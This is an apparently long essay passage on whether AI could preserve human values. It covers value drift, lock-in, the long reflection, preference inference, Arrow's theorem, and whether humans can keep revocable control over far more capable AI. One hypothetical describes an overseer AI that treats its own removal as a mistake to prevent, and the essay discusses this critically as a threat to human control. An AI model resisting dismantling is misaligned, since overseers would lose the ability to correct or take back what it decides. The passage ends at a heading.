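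This calculation assumes that losses happen at a constant rate and that lost values never return. Aristotle lived about 94 generations ago. If each generation kept 95 percent of the previous generation's values, less than 1 percent of what his contemporaries valued would be left, yet modern readers recognise much of what he wrote about courage and friendship. Some values probably reappear in each generation because human nature or people's circumstances favour them.

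In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris argues that a society's values depend mostly on its circumstances, above all on how it gets its energy. As he puts it, "each age gets the thought it needs". Foragers rebuked men who gave orders. Farmers obeyed kings and husbands, and accepted slavery. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour democracy and openness. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, describes the mechanism as a kind of selection. Farming communities whose values suited farming were more likely to survive, so nearly all farming societies ended up with similar values.

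If that is right, AI could undermine democratic values without anyone arguing against them. Fossil-fuel economies needed educated workers who could move and speak fairly freely, but an economy run by machines might not need them. Morris already expects the current change in energy sources to make many of today's most cherished values less useful.

The end of slavery fits this theory only partly. Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, as Morris might predict. But slavery was still profitable there, and Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, to give it up. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition was far from inevitable and owed much to particular campaigners.

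Hanson worries that selection no longer keeps cultures healthy. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed and the bends ahead. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and if one adopted customs that weakened it against war, famine or disease, its neighbours soon replaced it. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share one culture, and cultures hardly ever die. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains that Hanson draws on biology, where he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

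The most plausible symptom of drift he gives is falling birth rates. If present trends continue, he expects groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, about 400,000 Amish would become 13 billion in 300 years, but only if they kept having large families and hardly any of their children left the community.

Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that makes a culture less able to survive, whether or not people endorse it. By his standard, slavery may have been a sound custom for a farming society, and the abolitionists look like the activists he blames for pushing changes unrelated to survival. He argues correctly that a lineage that dies out can't achieve any of its other goals, but a lineage's survival doesn't show that its values were worth keeping. He considers remedies such as splitting the world into isolated groups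 and bringing back poverty, war and disease, and concedes that they would do severe harm.

### Lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. So far, every ruler who wanted this has failed, including Hitler, whose planned thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. Rulers die, their successors reinterpret their words, officials defect and subjects rebel.

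In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. Computers can store many copies of information and compare them to correct errors. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding values, each with a 1 percent chance of corruption in a given year, and repairs them by majority vote. The chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 100,000, and extra copies would make it far smaller. Since a written text needs interpreting, the institution could also store AI minds that understood the values and could apply them to unforeseen situations. Its AI officials and soldiers would not grow old, and it could reset any whose goals had changed. If the world's main powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue the same values for millions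 of years, and perhaps trillions.

They are describing what would be technically feasible, not predicting that anyone will do it. MacAskill thinks something like it is fairly likely. His summary for the research organisation Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, also mentions a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and people's ability to make lasting changes to themselves. In the full Forethought paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects about a third of the variance in the value of the future (a measure of how widely the possibilities differ) to disappear this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

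In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's earlier work, Hanson doubts that anyone could gain enough power to impose stable values everywhere, except perhaps an AI that improved itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. He adds that even this AI would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever.

Hanson also notices that MacAskill wants a central power to keep competition from deciding which values survive. More generally, preventing drift requires someone to have the power to stop values from changing, and whoever has that power could also lock them in.

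Constitutions soften the dilemma by allowing some changes and forbidding others. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but allows most other amendments. The United States Constitution protected something much worse, the import of slaves, which neither Congress nor an amendment could ban until 1808. A ban took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed it. In both countries, someone had to judge which principles to protect, and an AI that enforced such a judgement perfectly would also enforce any mistake in it.

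### A long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity put off its largest decisions until it understands them better. In Ord's version, set out in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent catastrophes, then spend a long time working out what is worth pursuing, and only then act on the answer. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a description from the Global Priorities Institute in which this period of reflection might take tens of thousands of years and come before any attempt to spread to the stars.

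Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could eliminate the great risks before reflecting, or reflect for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment. He also suspects that moral thinking needs real situations. The history of slavery supports this view, since many British readers turned against slavery after reading the life stories of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano.

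Waiting can also harm people. If the Athenians had reflected for 10,000 years before changing anything important, slavery in their silver mines would have continued throughout. Defenders of a long reflection can reply that they want to postpone only irreversible decisions, and that Athens could have freed its slaves without making one. But the delay would still have done irreversible harm to the slaves who died in the mines before it ended.

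*For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord has since explained he didn't mean the long reflection as an exact plan, and argues that AI could do an enormous amount of the thinking quickly. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) describes how far estimates of its length have fallen. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that 10 billion people might debate for 10,000 years. Torges's impression is that people in the field now take weeks or months seriously. The usual argument is that AI might compress a century of intellectual progress into a decade, but that tenfold speed-up would only shorten 10,000 years to 1,000. Finishing in a month would require a 120,000-fold speed-up.

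Torges objects that AI can speed up learning much more than it can speed up changes in what people value. A slaveholder could read every argument for abolition in a month, but he might need years to start treating his former slaves as equals, or that change might come only with his children. If AI systems did all the reflecting themselves, people would have to take the conclusions on trust, much as in the adviser case.

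Forethought's recent proposals are less demanding than a worldwide pause. *Why viatopia is important* quotes MacAskill describing his goal, "viatopia", as a society with little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful decisions on major questions. Forethought's *Better Futures* suggests several ways to keep options open, including preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, making explicitly temporary commitments, and slowing the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that could follow once AI designs better AI). Most of these would be useful even if people did little reflecting afterwards. For example, a space treaty that expired after thirty years would do limited harm if its terms turned out to be wrong.

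But to keep options open, someone has to stop people from closing them. If a company launched self-copying probes at close to the speed of light, nobody could call them back, so some authority would need the power to prevent such launches everywhere. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because preventing a worse lock-in would require locking in some institutions. His approach makes the paradox less severe, since those institutions could protect the freedom to revise values without fixing the values themselves. It doesn't prevent values from drifting, and people whose values had drifted for a thousand years might well see the change as progress.

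### When agency and values conflict

Even if a long reflection succeeded and people learned what was worth preserving, their grandchildren might choose something else, just as a farmer's children might build a golf course on the family land. An AI could prevent that only by restraining the people making the choice, so nobody can guarantee both that people will stay free and that their values will survive.

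Price and Vold arrive at a similar conflict by starting from the need for safety. They argue that because people often behave badly, powerful machines must be ethically better than us. They identify two problems with this. The "getting started" problem is how to tell such machines what to aim for when people are confused and divided about it. The "destination" problem is that if we succeed in building them, we may lose our autonomy to these moral guides. For instance, an AI that allocated health care more fairly would take away some of the discretion that senior doctors now have. Price and Vold ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where they might not notice the fences. But they point out that losing the freedom to keep slaves, or to put children to work in factories, was progress.

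Those were freedoms to harm other people. If an AI had freed the slaves of Athens, it would have restrained the citizens, but the slaves would have gained far more agency than the citizens lost. Abolition by vote would still have been different, because the citizens could have repealed their own law.

The conflict is harder to settle when nobody else is harmed. Suppose that in 2200 almost everyone wants a treatment that permanently removes grief, along with the ability to love anyone enough to grieve. They understand what it does, and nobody has manipulated them. An AI guarding human values would have to refuse them the treatment. Someone who puts agency first would let them have it, but someone who puts love first would say their contentment afterwards doesn't make up for losing the ability to love this way.

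If freedom is itself a human value, a guardian that took it away would fail to preserve human values. Yudkowsky includes "freely choosing" among the things that make a future worthwhile, but including it doesn't determine how much of the other values to give up for it. And if people freely decided to stop making choices, the guardian would have to override that decision to preserve their freedom.

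People could also agree to the restraint in advance, as Andrea did when she gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard. But Andrea was restraining only herself. If people in 2030 told an AI to guard their values for a thousand years, they would mostly be restraining people who had not yet been born.

A guardian that could delay decisions but not block them would restrict people less. Britain's House of Lords has roughly this power, since it can delay most laws for about a year. An AI with a similar power could make people ask for the treatment twice, twenty years apart, which would stop many changes that people wanted only briefly. If they still wanted the treatment after twenty years, they would get it, and that way of loving would be permanently lost.

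## Whether there are definite human values to preserve

Even a guardian that could only delay decisions would need to know which ones threatened human values. Some critics doubt that "human values" refers to anything definite. People contradict themselves, change their minds and disagree with one another, so an AI told to preserve their values might find several incompatible sets that fit the instruction equally well. This problem would most affect two of the four readings of preservation, present values and extrapolated values, because both require the AI to work out what people want.

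### What one person wants

Every evening a canteen offers Maria cake or fruit, and she chooses cake. She may prefer cake and choose rationally, which is the obvious explanation, or she may prefer fruit and be perfectly irrational, always choosing what she likes least. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which is true, because both explanations predict cake every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They call what a person would do in every possible situation her policy, π. Her reward function, R, scores how much she wants each thing. Her planner, p, is all of her reasoning, including its biases, and it turns what she wants into what she does:

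p(R) = π.

Even an AI that knew π perfectly would have one equation with two unknowns, R and the planner. For any R it proposed, some planner would satisfy the equation, such as one that has Maria take the cake no matter what she wants.

A wrong guess can be harmful. Suppose the dessert Maria really prefers is worth 1 point to her and the other is worth −1. Serving her the wrong one leaves her 2 points worse off than serving her the right one. If the AI can't tell which is which, its safest option is to toss a coin, which leaves her 1 point worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that generalizes this. Whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

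Scientists who have several explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the irrational fruit lover is hardly more complicated than the rational cake lover, because a programmer can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.

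The simplest explanations are absurd. Any explanation of Maria's behaviour must reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. Three explanations add almost nothing to that minimum. Maria may want nothing and just follow her policy. She may always want to do exactly what she does. Or she may want never to do what she does, and fail every time. A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to describe her mistakes, such as giving in when she is tired even though she would rather lose weight. Suppose an absurd explanation adds 100 bits to the policy and a sensible one adds 10,000. An AI that halved its confidence in an explanation for every extra bit would practically rule out the sensible one.

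The proof does not establish that sensible explanations are longer, but there is evidence for this conjecture. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person's errors would need a huge number of such details. The length of an explanation also depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but they would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

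### The assumptions people make about one another

In practice, nobody would take Maria for a perfectly irrational fruit lover. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Even a modest assumption greatly narrows the plausible interpretations of someone's behavior. If people get easy choices right nine times out of ten, Maria is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely to choose cake ten times in a row if she prefers cake as if she prefers fruit.

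This assumption fails when people make the same mistake again and again. It implies that a man who has smoked every day for twenty years, while trying to quit, overwhelmingly wants to smoke. To understand him, the AI would need another assumption, perhaps that what he says when he is calm counts for more than what he does when he craves a cigarette. That assumption is close to Frankfurt's account of the will, and philosophers dispute both for the same reasons. The AI can't avoid making assumptions by asking him, because his answer is more behaviour to interpret, and a perfectly irrational person would give the wrong answer too.

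These assumptions rest partly on the similarity between people. Maria's neighbours have bodies and brains much like hers, so they can imagine being in her place. That explains why they agree about the cake, but it doesn't prove them right. The assumptions also depend on culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A language model trained on human writing picks up both people's shared assumptions and their disagreements.

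So Maria may have definite preferences, even though her behaviour alone can't reveal them. A chess program's goal is easy to find because its code specifies what counts as winning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that human brains don't seem to have a place where goals are written down. A brain scan might reveal both the smoker's craving and his resolution to quit, but someone would still have to decide which was his goal.

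### What people would want after reflection

The smoker might be able to decide for himself if he had better information and more time to think. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want under those conditions. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't given him what he wants.

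For humanity as a whole, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where these predicted wishes were clear and largely in agreement. It would consider how strong and settled the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 percent.

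Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI more cautious. "Spread" means the AI can't predict what a person would come to want, for example because it depends on chance. "Muddle" means the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. All three should make the AI much more reluctant to bring something about than to prevent something. If people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they already have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt to predict them should fail visibly and safely.

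Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point, since the procedure could be replaced with a better one if people were predicted to want that. But programmers would still have to choose the initial definition. He accepted that different initial definitions might lead to different stable results, and didn't much mind as long as the result was a nice place to live.

Philosophers had already debated a similar idea about individuals. According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for Maria is what an imagined, fully informed version of Maria would want for her actual self. David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single person could have all the information needed, because comparing lives fairly requires knowing what each is like from the inside. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish, for example, may be not knowing much about other ways of living. The adviser could have that experience only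 by forgetting the other lives, and would then be unable to compare them. Sobel also suggested that the adviser might see Maria's life the way Maria would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Maria would be better off dead. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information could change a person so much that her opinions would no longer have any special authority over her original self.

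The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. Two of Yudkowsky's examples illustrate this. Telling Fred where the diamond is corrects a belief without changing his goal. In the other example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would disregard his wish because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Few people would object, but the AI is choosing between two things Fred wants, and it acts on his belief about hatred only because the procedure gives that belief priority.

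Carlsmith takes this worry furthest. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and the best explanation it can give is that this is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith himself would prefer a field of happy puppies. The larger mind may see something precious that he can't, or it may have lost touch with everything he cares about. A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist's ideal self will have very different values depending on whether it has read the novel, and it isn't obvious whether it should read it.

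In Carlsmith's view, there may be no fact about which idealization procedure is right. Even if the altruist knew everything about the world, she wouldn't know how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or a calm judgement against a passionate one. She could choose a procedure by her present standards, but these may conflict or be mistaken. To use the standards she would have after reflection, she would first have to decide how to reflect. Nor is a procedure right just because the person it produces approves of it, since brainwashing can also produce people who approve of what was done to them.

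All reasonable procedures might lead to the same values, but nobody knows whether they do. Even small steps that a person endorses could lead to very different values. A man drawn to both solitude and family life might spend a winter in a monastery, like it, stay, and come to see family ties as a distraction. If he spent that winter with his sister's children instead, he might come to see solitude as a way of hiding from people. He would have approved of each step in either case.

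Carlsmith still thinks some choices would be mistakes for him, such as spending his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, because hardly any plausible ideal version of him would want to do that. Where the ideal versions disagree, he thinks people must choose which to listen to, and that they partly create their values by choosing. An AI that picked the idealization procedure for them would be making that choice in their place.

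### What many people want together

Even if each person had definite values, people could still disagree. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla, the councillors who voted on the tax system, must tell an AI what to protect first when it can't protect everything.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Freedom | Safety | Tradition |
| Ben | Safety | Tradition | Freedom |
| Carla | Tradition | Freedom | Safety |

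The council prefers freedom to safety, safety to tradition, and tradition to freedom, each by two votes to one. Whichever it chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If the council votes in two rounds, the chair can decide the result by choosing which two options go first. A first vote between freedom and safety eliminates safety, and tradition then beats freedom. Starting with safety against tradition makes freedom the winner, and starting with tradition against freedom makes safety the winner. Three people can rank three options without ties in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle of this kind.

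The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that methods other than majority voting also have this sort of problem. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents it, concerns rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of people into a collective ranking. If there are more than two options, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions.

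| Condition | What it requires | What people could have without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including ties | Majority voting, where people's rankings are similar enough |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting with cycles, or a group whose members each have a veto |
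| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group | Rules that can ignore unanimous wishes |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always shares | Rule by one person |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If nobody's ranking of two options changes, the group's ranking of those two doesn't change either | Points systems |

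Few people would give up the non-dictatorship condition. But using a single ruler's preferences as the collective ranking would meet the other four conditions, so consistency alone is a poor reason to trust whoever speaks for humanity. Giving everyone a veto would prevent dictatorship, but it would leave most questions undecided. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem when every possible version of a person could veto an AI's actions.

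Unrestricted domain is easier to give up. Suppose voters are deciding how many days an AI may run a power station without human review. Each voter has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters never produces a cycle, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Freedom, safety and tradition don't lie along a line as numbers of days do, though there is evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern.

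Independence is the most disputed condition. The Borda count, which violates it, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose three voters rank freedom first, safety second and tradition third, while two rank safety first, tradition second and freedom third. Safety wins by 7 points to 6. If the two voters then move tradition below freedom, freedom wins by 8 points to 7, although no voter has changed how they rank freedom against safety. The two voters therefore have a reason to rank freedom last even if they prefer it to tradition.

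People could also provide more information than a ranking contains, such as how strongly they feel. Arrow thought it made no sense to add up different people's strength of feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker read the theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible, while Sen and others took it to show that rankings alone are not enough for good collective choices. Yudkowsky's procedure is closer to Sen's view, since it considers how strongly people hold their wishes. But somebody would have to decide how the strength of Fred's wishes compares with that of Steve's, and behaviour alone can't determine this, just as it can't determine what Maria wants.

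Arrow's theorem, like the discursive dilemma, shows that a group may have no single consistent will. But its members may share many values. If they all prefer one option to another, every rule that satisfies weak Pareto ranks the preferred option higher.

### Agreement without shared values

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people don't have to agree on which morality is true to align AI. They need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a precedent. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. Gabriel also considers which principles people would choose if they didn't know what position they would hold in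 society. Few would then choose rule by a few people, because they would almost certainly be among the ruled.

People agree on such principles most easily when they are general, but may still apply them differently. Two governments can both endorse a right to privacy but disagree about whether an AI may read everyone's messages to prevent terrorism.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. For example, Maria and a dietitian who disapproves of cake could agree that a canteen's AI should answer questions about calories truthfully and not nag.

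This view also changes how to interpret the choices people make when training chatbots. Companies ask people to choose the better of two answers and treat the choices as preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates Zhi-Xuan and co-authors' view that such choices are judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". A judge at a dog show can likewise pick the best poodle without wanting a poodle. The paper adds that training relies on a snapshot of these judgements, even though users and the world change.

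Roles help most when people already know what good performance looks like, as they do for a tutor or a translator. A superintelligence that ran the economy would have no established role, so the people negotiating its standards would have to settle many of the questions they had hoped to avoid, including how to rank freedom, safety and tradition.

Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan also contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., 2025), a more ambitious proposal to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. It describes how a person's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, daily active users for the company that runs it, and quarterly revenue for the market. Written principles have a different weakness. An AI told only to "be helpful" has to guess whether helping a student means giving her the answers to a take-home exam.

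One proposed remedy is "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values are connected and justified. A thick model might represent that someone values her health because she wants to be there for her children. It would not prescribe her values.

One experiment used a language model to interview Americans about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they named things to pay attention to, such as whether she could talk to a mentor she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another. The researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph" that showed the values the group considered wisest. Eighty-nine percent of participants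 agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but people can reach a poor answer through a process they think is fair. All the participants were also from one country. Edelman and colleagues criticize attempts to correct people's preferences by imagining what they would want with "full information", because someone has to decide what that means. Their own approach requires similar decisions. For example, the interviews try to find the values beneath ideological slogans, but someone who says "follow the Bible" may mean exactly that. One advantage of thick models is that people can inspect and challenge them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

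### How much vagueness is harmless

None of these proposals makes "human values" precise, but many vague ideas are still useful, including health. People disagree about whether deafness is a disorder and when sadness becomes an illness. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, someone who asks an AI for help with healthy living may care more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. Still, cholera is bad for health on any reasonable definition, and doctors eradicated smallpox without first agreeing on what health is.

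Human values also rule out many outcomes. An AI that tortured everyone for a thousand years would violate them on any assumptions about human error that Maria's neighbours would accept. Hardly any plausible idealization would make people want this outcome, and almost everyone would rank it last, so there would be no cycle to resolve. Developers can therefore know that some outcomes are unacceptable without an exact definition of human values.

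Vague values are more dangerous if an AI has to find the best outcome than if it only has to avoid terrible ones. People who think health means a long life and people who think it means vigour both want clean water. But an AI that maximized length of life might keep everyone indoors on a strict diet, while one that maximized vigour might give everyone stimulants that killed them at fifty. The more powerful the AI, the more these outcomes could differ.

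It also matters who interprets the vague idea, and whether anyone can overrule them. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", treating a desire to reform society as a symptom, and confined them in hospitals. The vagueness of the idea of mental health made this easier, but the practice did so much harm because patients had no independent court or doctor to appeal to.

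If people can correct an AI, it can work with a rough idea of human values, just as a hospital can work with a rough idea of health. The overseer has a harder task because nobody can overrule it. It could easily recognize that a war that killed billions was a grave mistake. But if almost everyone wanted the treatment that removes both grief and deep love, there might be no fact about whether the treatment conflicted with human values, and the overseer would have to decide for them.

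## Whether human control can last once AI is far more capable

An AI can work with a rough idea of human values as long as people can correct it, and the simplest correction is to take a decision away from it. Revocable delegation means letting an AI decide while people keep a real power to take the decision back. This is the most modest form of human control, because it allows machines to do nearly all the work as long as people can stop them. A parliament can pass a law that gives some human the last word, but that power is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it or couldn't bear the consequences of using it.

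### What people need in order to take a decision back

Suppose a city lets an AI system decide 10,000 benefit claims a day, and the council can cancel the arrangement by majority vote at any meeting. That power is real only if somebody can tell when something is wrong, such as when the system starts rejecting people who can't read its letters. They must also be able to act in time, which is easier if the harm is a late payment than if it is an eviction. The city must be able to manage without the system. And neither the system nor the company that sells it can have influenced the councillors so that they no longer want to cancel.

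People can lose control of a system by losing just one of the abilities that control requires. A passenger in a driverless car who sees a wall coming knows that something is wrong but can't act in time. A hospital may learn that its scheduling software treats nurses unfairly and keep using it, because nobody there remembers how to draw up a rota. People who rely on an AI adviser could stop listening to it tomorrow, but they would do so only if the adviser recommended it.

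The overseer case leaves open whether people can remove the overseer, which is the detail that matters most here. If the overseer would let people dismantle it after a vote, they have delegated the prevention of catastrophes revocably. If it counts its own removal among the grave mistakes it has to prevent, they can never take the job back. Under the ruling few, only the few can revoke the delegation, so a definition of revocable delegation has to specify who can revoke it.

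### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of human control over machines sets different conditions. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven presented it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), where they tried to define "meaningful human control". Campaigners against weapons that choose their own targets had made this a popular demand before anyone had defined it well.

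Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, a driverless ambulance should brake for a child but not for a plastic bag. Their "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

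Neither condition requires that anyone can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted their account from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who agreed with Frankfurt that Jones can be responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. A benevolent overseer that nobody could switch off could therefore pass the tracking test, because it responds to people's reasons for avoiding a great war. A benefits system with an excellent off switch might fail the test by ignoring everything the councillors care about until someone used the switch. Tracking is about how well a system serves people's reasons now, so it does not establish revocability, which is whether people could change the arrangement if it stopped serving them.

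The tracing condition is likely to fail first as AI becomes more capable. If no engineer understands what a system can do, nobody meets the condition, even if someone has formally approved the system.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) focus on what people are trying to do rather than on the machine. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome isn't already certain, and to achieve them reliably. This requires the ability to change one's goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts that don't work against one another. By this definition, people could keep control of what they care about without controlling AI. They could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if badly designed AI systems disrupted the food supply and people no longer controlled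 whether they ate.

Chin and colleagues also point out that control exists at different levels. A council that no longer decides individual claims may still decide how much money goes to disabled people. This is an important defence of delegation, because people have always given up control of details to control larger things. But the levels are connected, because councillors who can't find out what happens to the claims can't tell whether their budget is doing what they intended.

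### One reviewer and 10,000 decisions

If checking a claim takes five minutes, one reviewer can check 96 in an eight-hour day, slightly under 1 percent of the 10,000. Checking all of them would take 105 reviewers, and the city would save much less money by using AI.

A small random sample can reveal a common fault quickly. Suppose the system gets 100 of the day's 10,000 claims wrong and the reviewer picks her 96 at random. She has about a 62 percent chance of coming across at least one wrong decision on the first day, and about a 99 percent chance within a five-day week. Her chances would be about the same if the system decided a million claims a day and got 1 percent of them wrong, although it would do a hundred times as much harm before she noticed. But if the system makes a single disastrous decision, the chance that she checks it that day is under 1 percent.

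These figures assume that she recognizes every wrong decision she reviews. If she recognizes only one in a hundred, she will need on average about 104 working days, or roughly five months, to find the first. More reviewers would help, but even 105 would find nothing if the errors were too subtle for any of them to recognize.

### The case that control cannot last

The argument that people will lose even this modest kind of control goes roughly as follows.

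1. AI far more capable than people will act for reasons that people can't follow.
2. People can't judge what they can't understand, so they won't know when to take a decision back.
3. Those who wait for human judgement will lose to competitors who don't.
4. As people stop doing the work, they lose the skill to do it, so taking it back becomes more and more costly.
5. So people will either give up the power to revoke or keep it only on paper.

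The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes most of this case in "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?", part of his *Keep The Future Human*. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast. Each day at the office, the staff would do nearly five months of work, so a weekly meeting would cover about two years of it. Aguirre expects that the chief executive's job would shrink to approving whatever the staff proposed, and that the proposals would usually be good.

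The first premise already holds to some extent. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI creators race to understand their creations*, report that leading developers admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes the sobering realization in 2023 that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive within his lifetime.

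The second premise is too strong. People often judge what they don't understand by its results. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still judge a surgeon by how many patients survive. Some answers are also far easier to check than to find. A computer may need years to find the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number, but anyone with a calculator program can confirm the answer in a second.

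The premise is more plausible where results take a long time to appear, or where nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI recommends a pension reform whose benefits should appear in forty years, and warns that the first twenty will be hard. If pensioners are worse off after ten years, that fits the AI's warning, but it would also happen if the reform were a mistake. People may therefore be able to make well-informed decisions about revoking an AI's authority for much longer in engineering and medicine than in politics, though politics is where they most want to stay in charge.

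### Competition to delegate

Aguirre thinks competition will push people to hand decisions over to AI. Students already use AI for assignments because other students do, and a general whose enemy uses AI to command faster than people can may feel he has no choice. The researcher John Schulman makes a similar point about business in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk about what could go wrong even if alignment succeeds. If AI outperformed people at nearly every job, owners would have a strong economic reason to let it run whole companies, which might then operate much faster than companies run by people.

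How much this matters depends on how much human review slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and one grows by 12 percent a year while the other grows by 10 percent because its managers delay some decisions by reviewing them. After twenty years the faster company is about 43 percent larger, and both may still be in business. If the faster one grows by 20 percent a year instead, it will be nearly six times as large. Review slows a company only slightly if it covers a few major decisions, but reviewing every decision would be ruinous.

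Competition can also punish companies for delegating too much. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The firm needed a rescue within days and was soon sold. But such losses discourage delegation only while the software is unreliable, so companies will fear them less as AI improves.

Laws can also remove the advantage of delegating. The European Union normally limits truck drivers to nine hours at the wheel a day. A haulier could deliver faster by ignoring the limit, but the limit has survived competition because inspectors check drivers' records and every haulier faces the same rule. A government could similarly require human approval for certain decisions. States have no common inspector whom they all obey, so the third premise is strongest for armies and intelligence services, and also strong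 for AI developers in rival countries.

### The cost of taking work back

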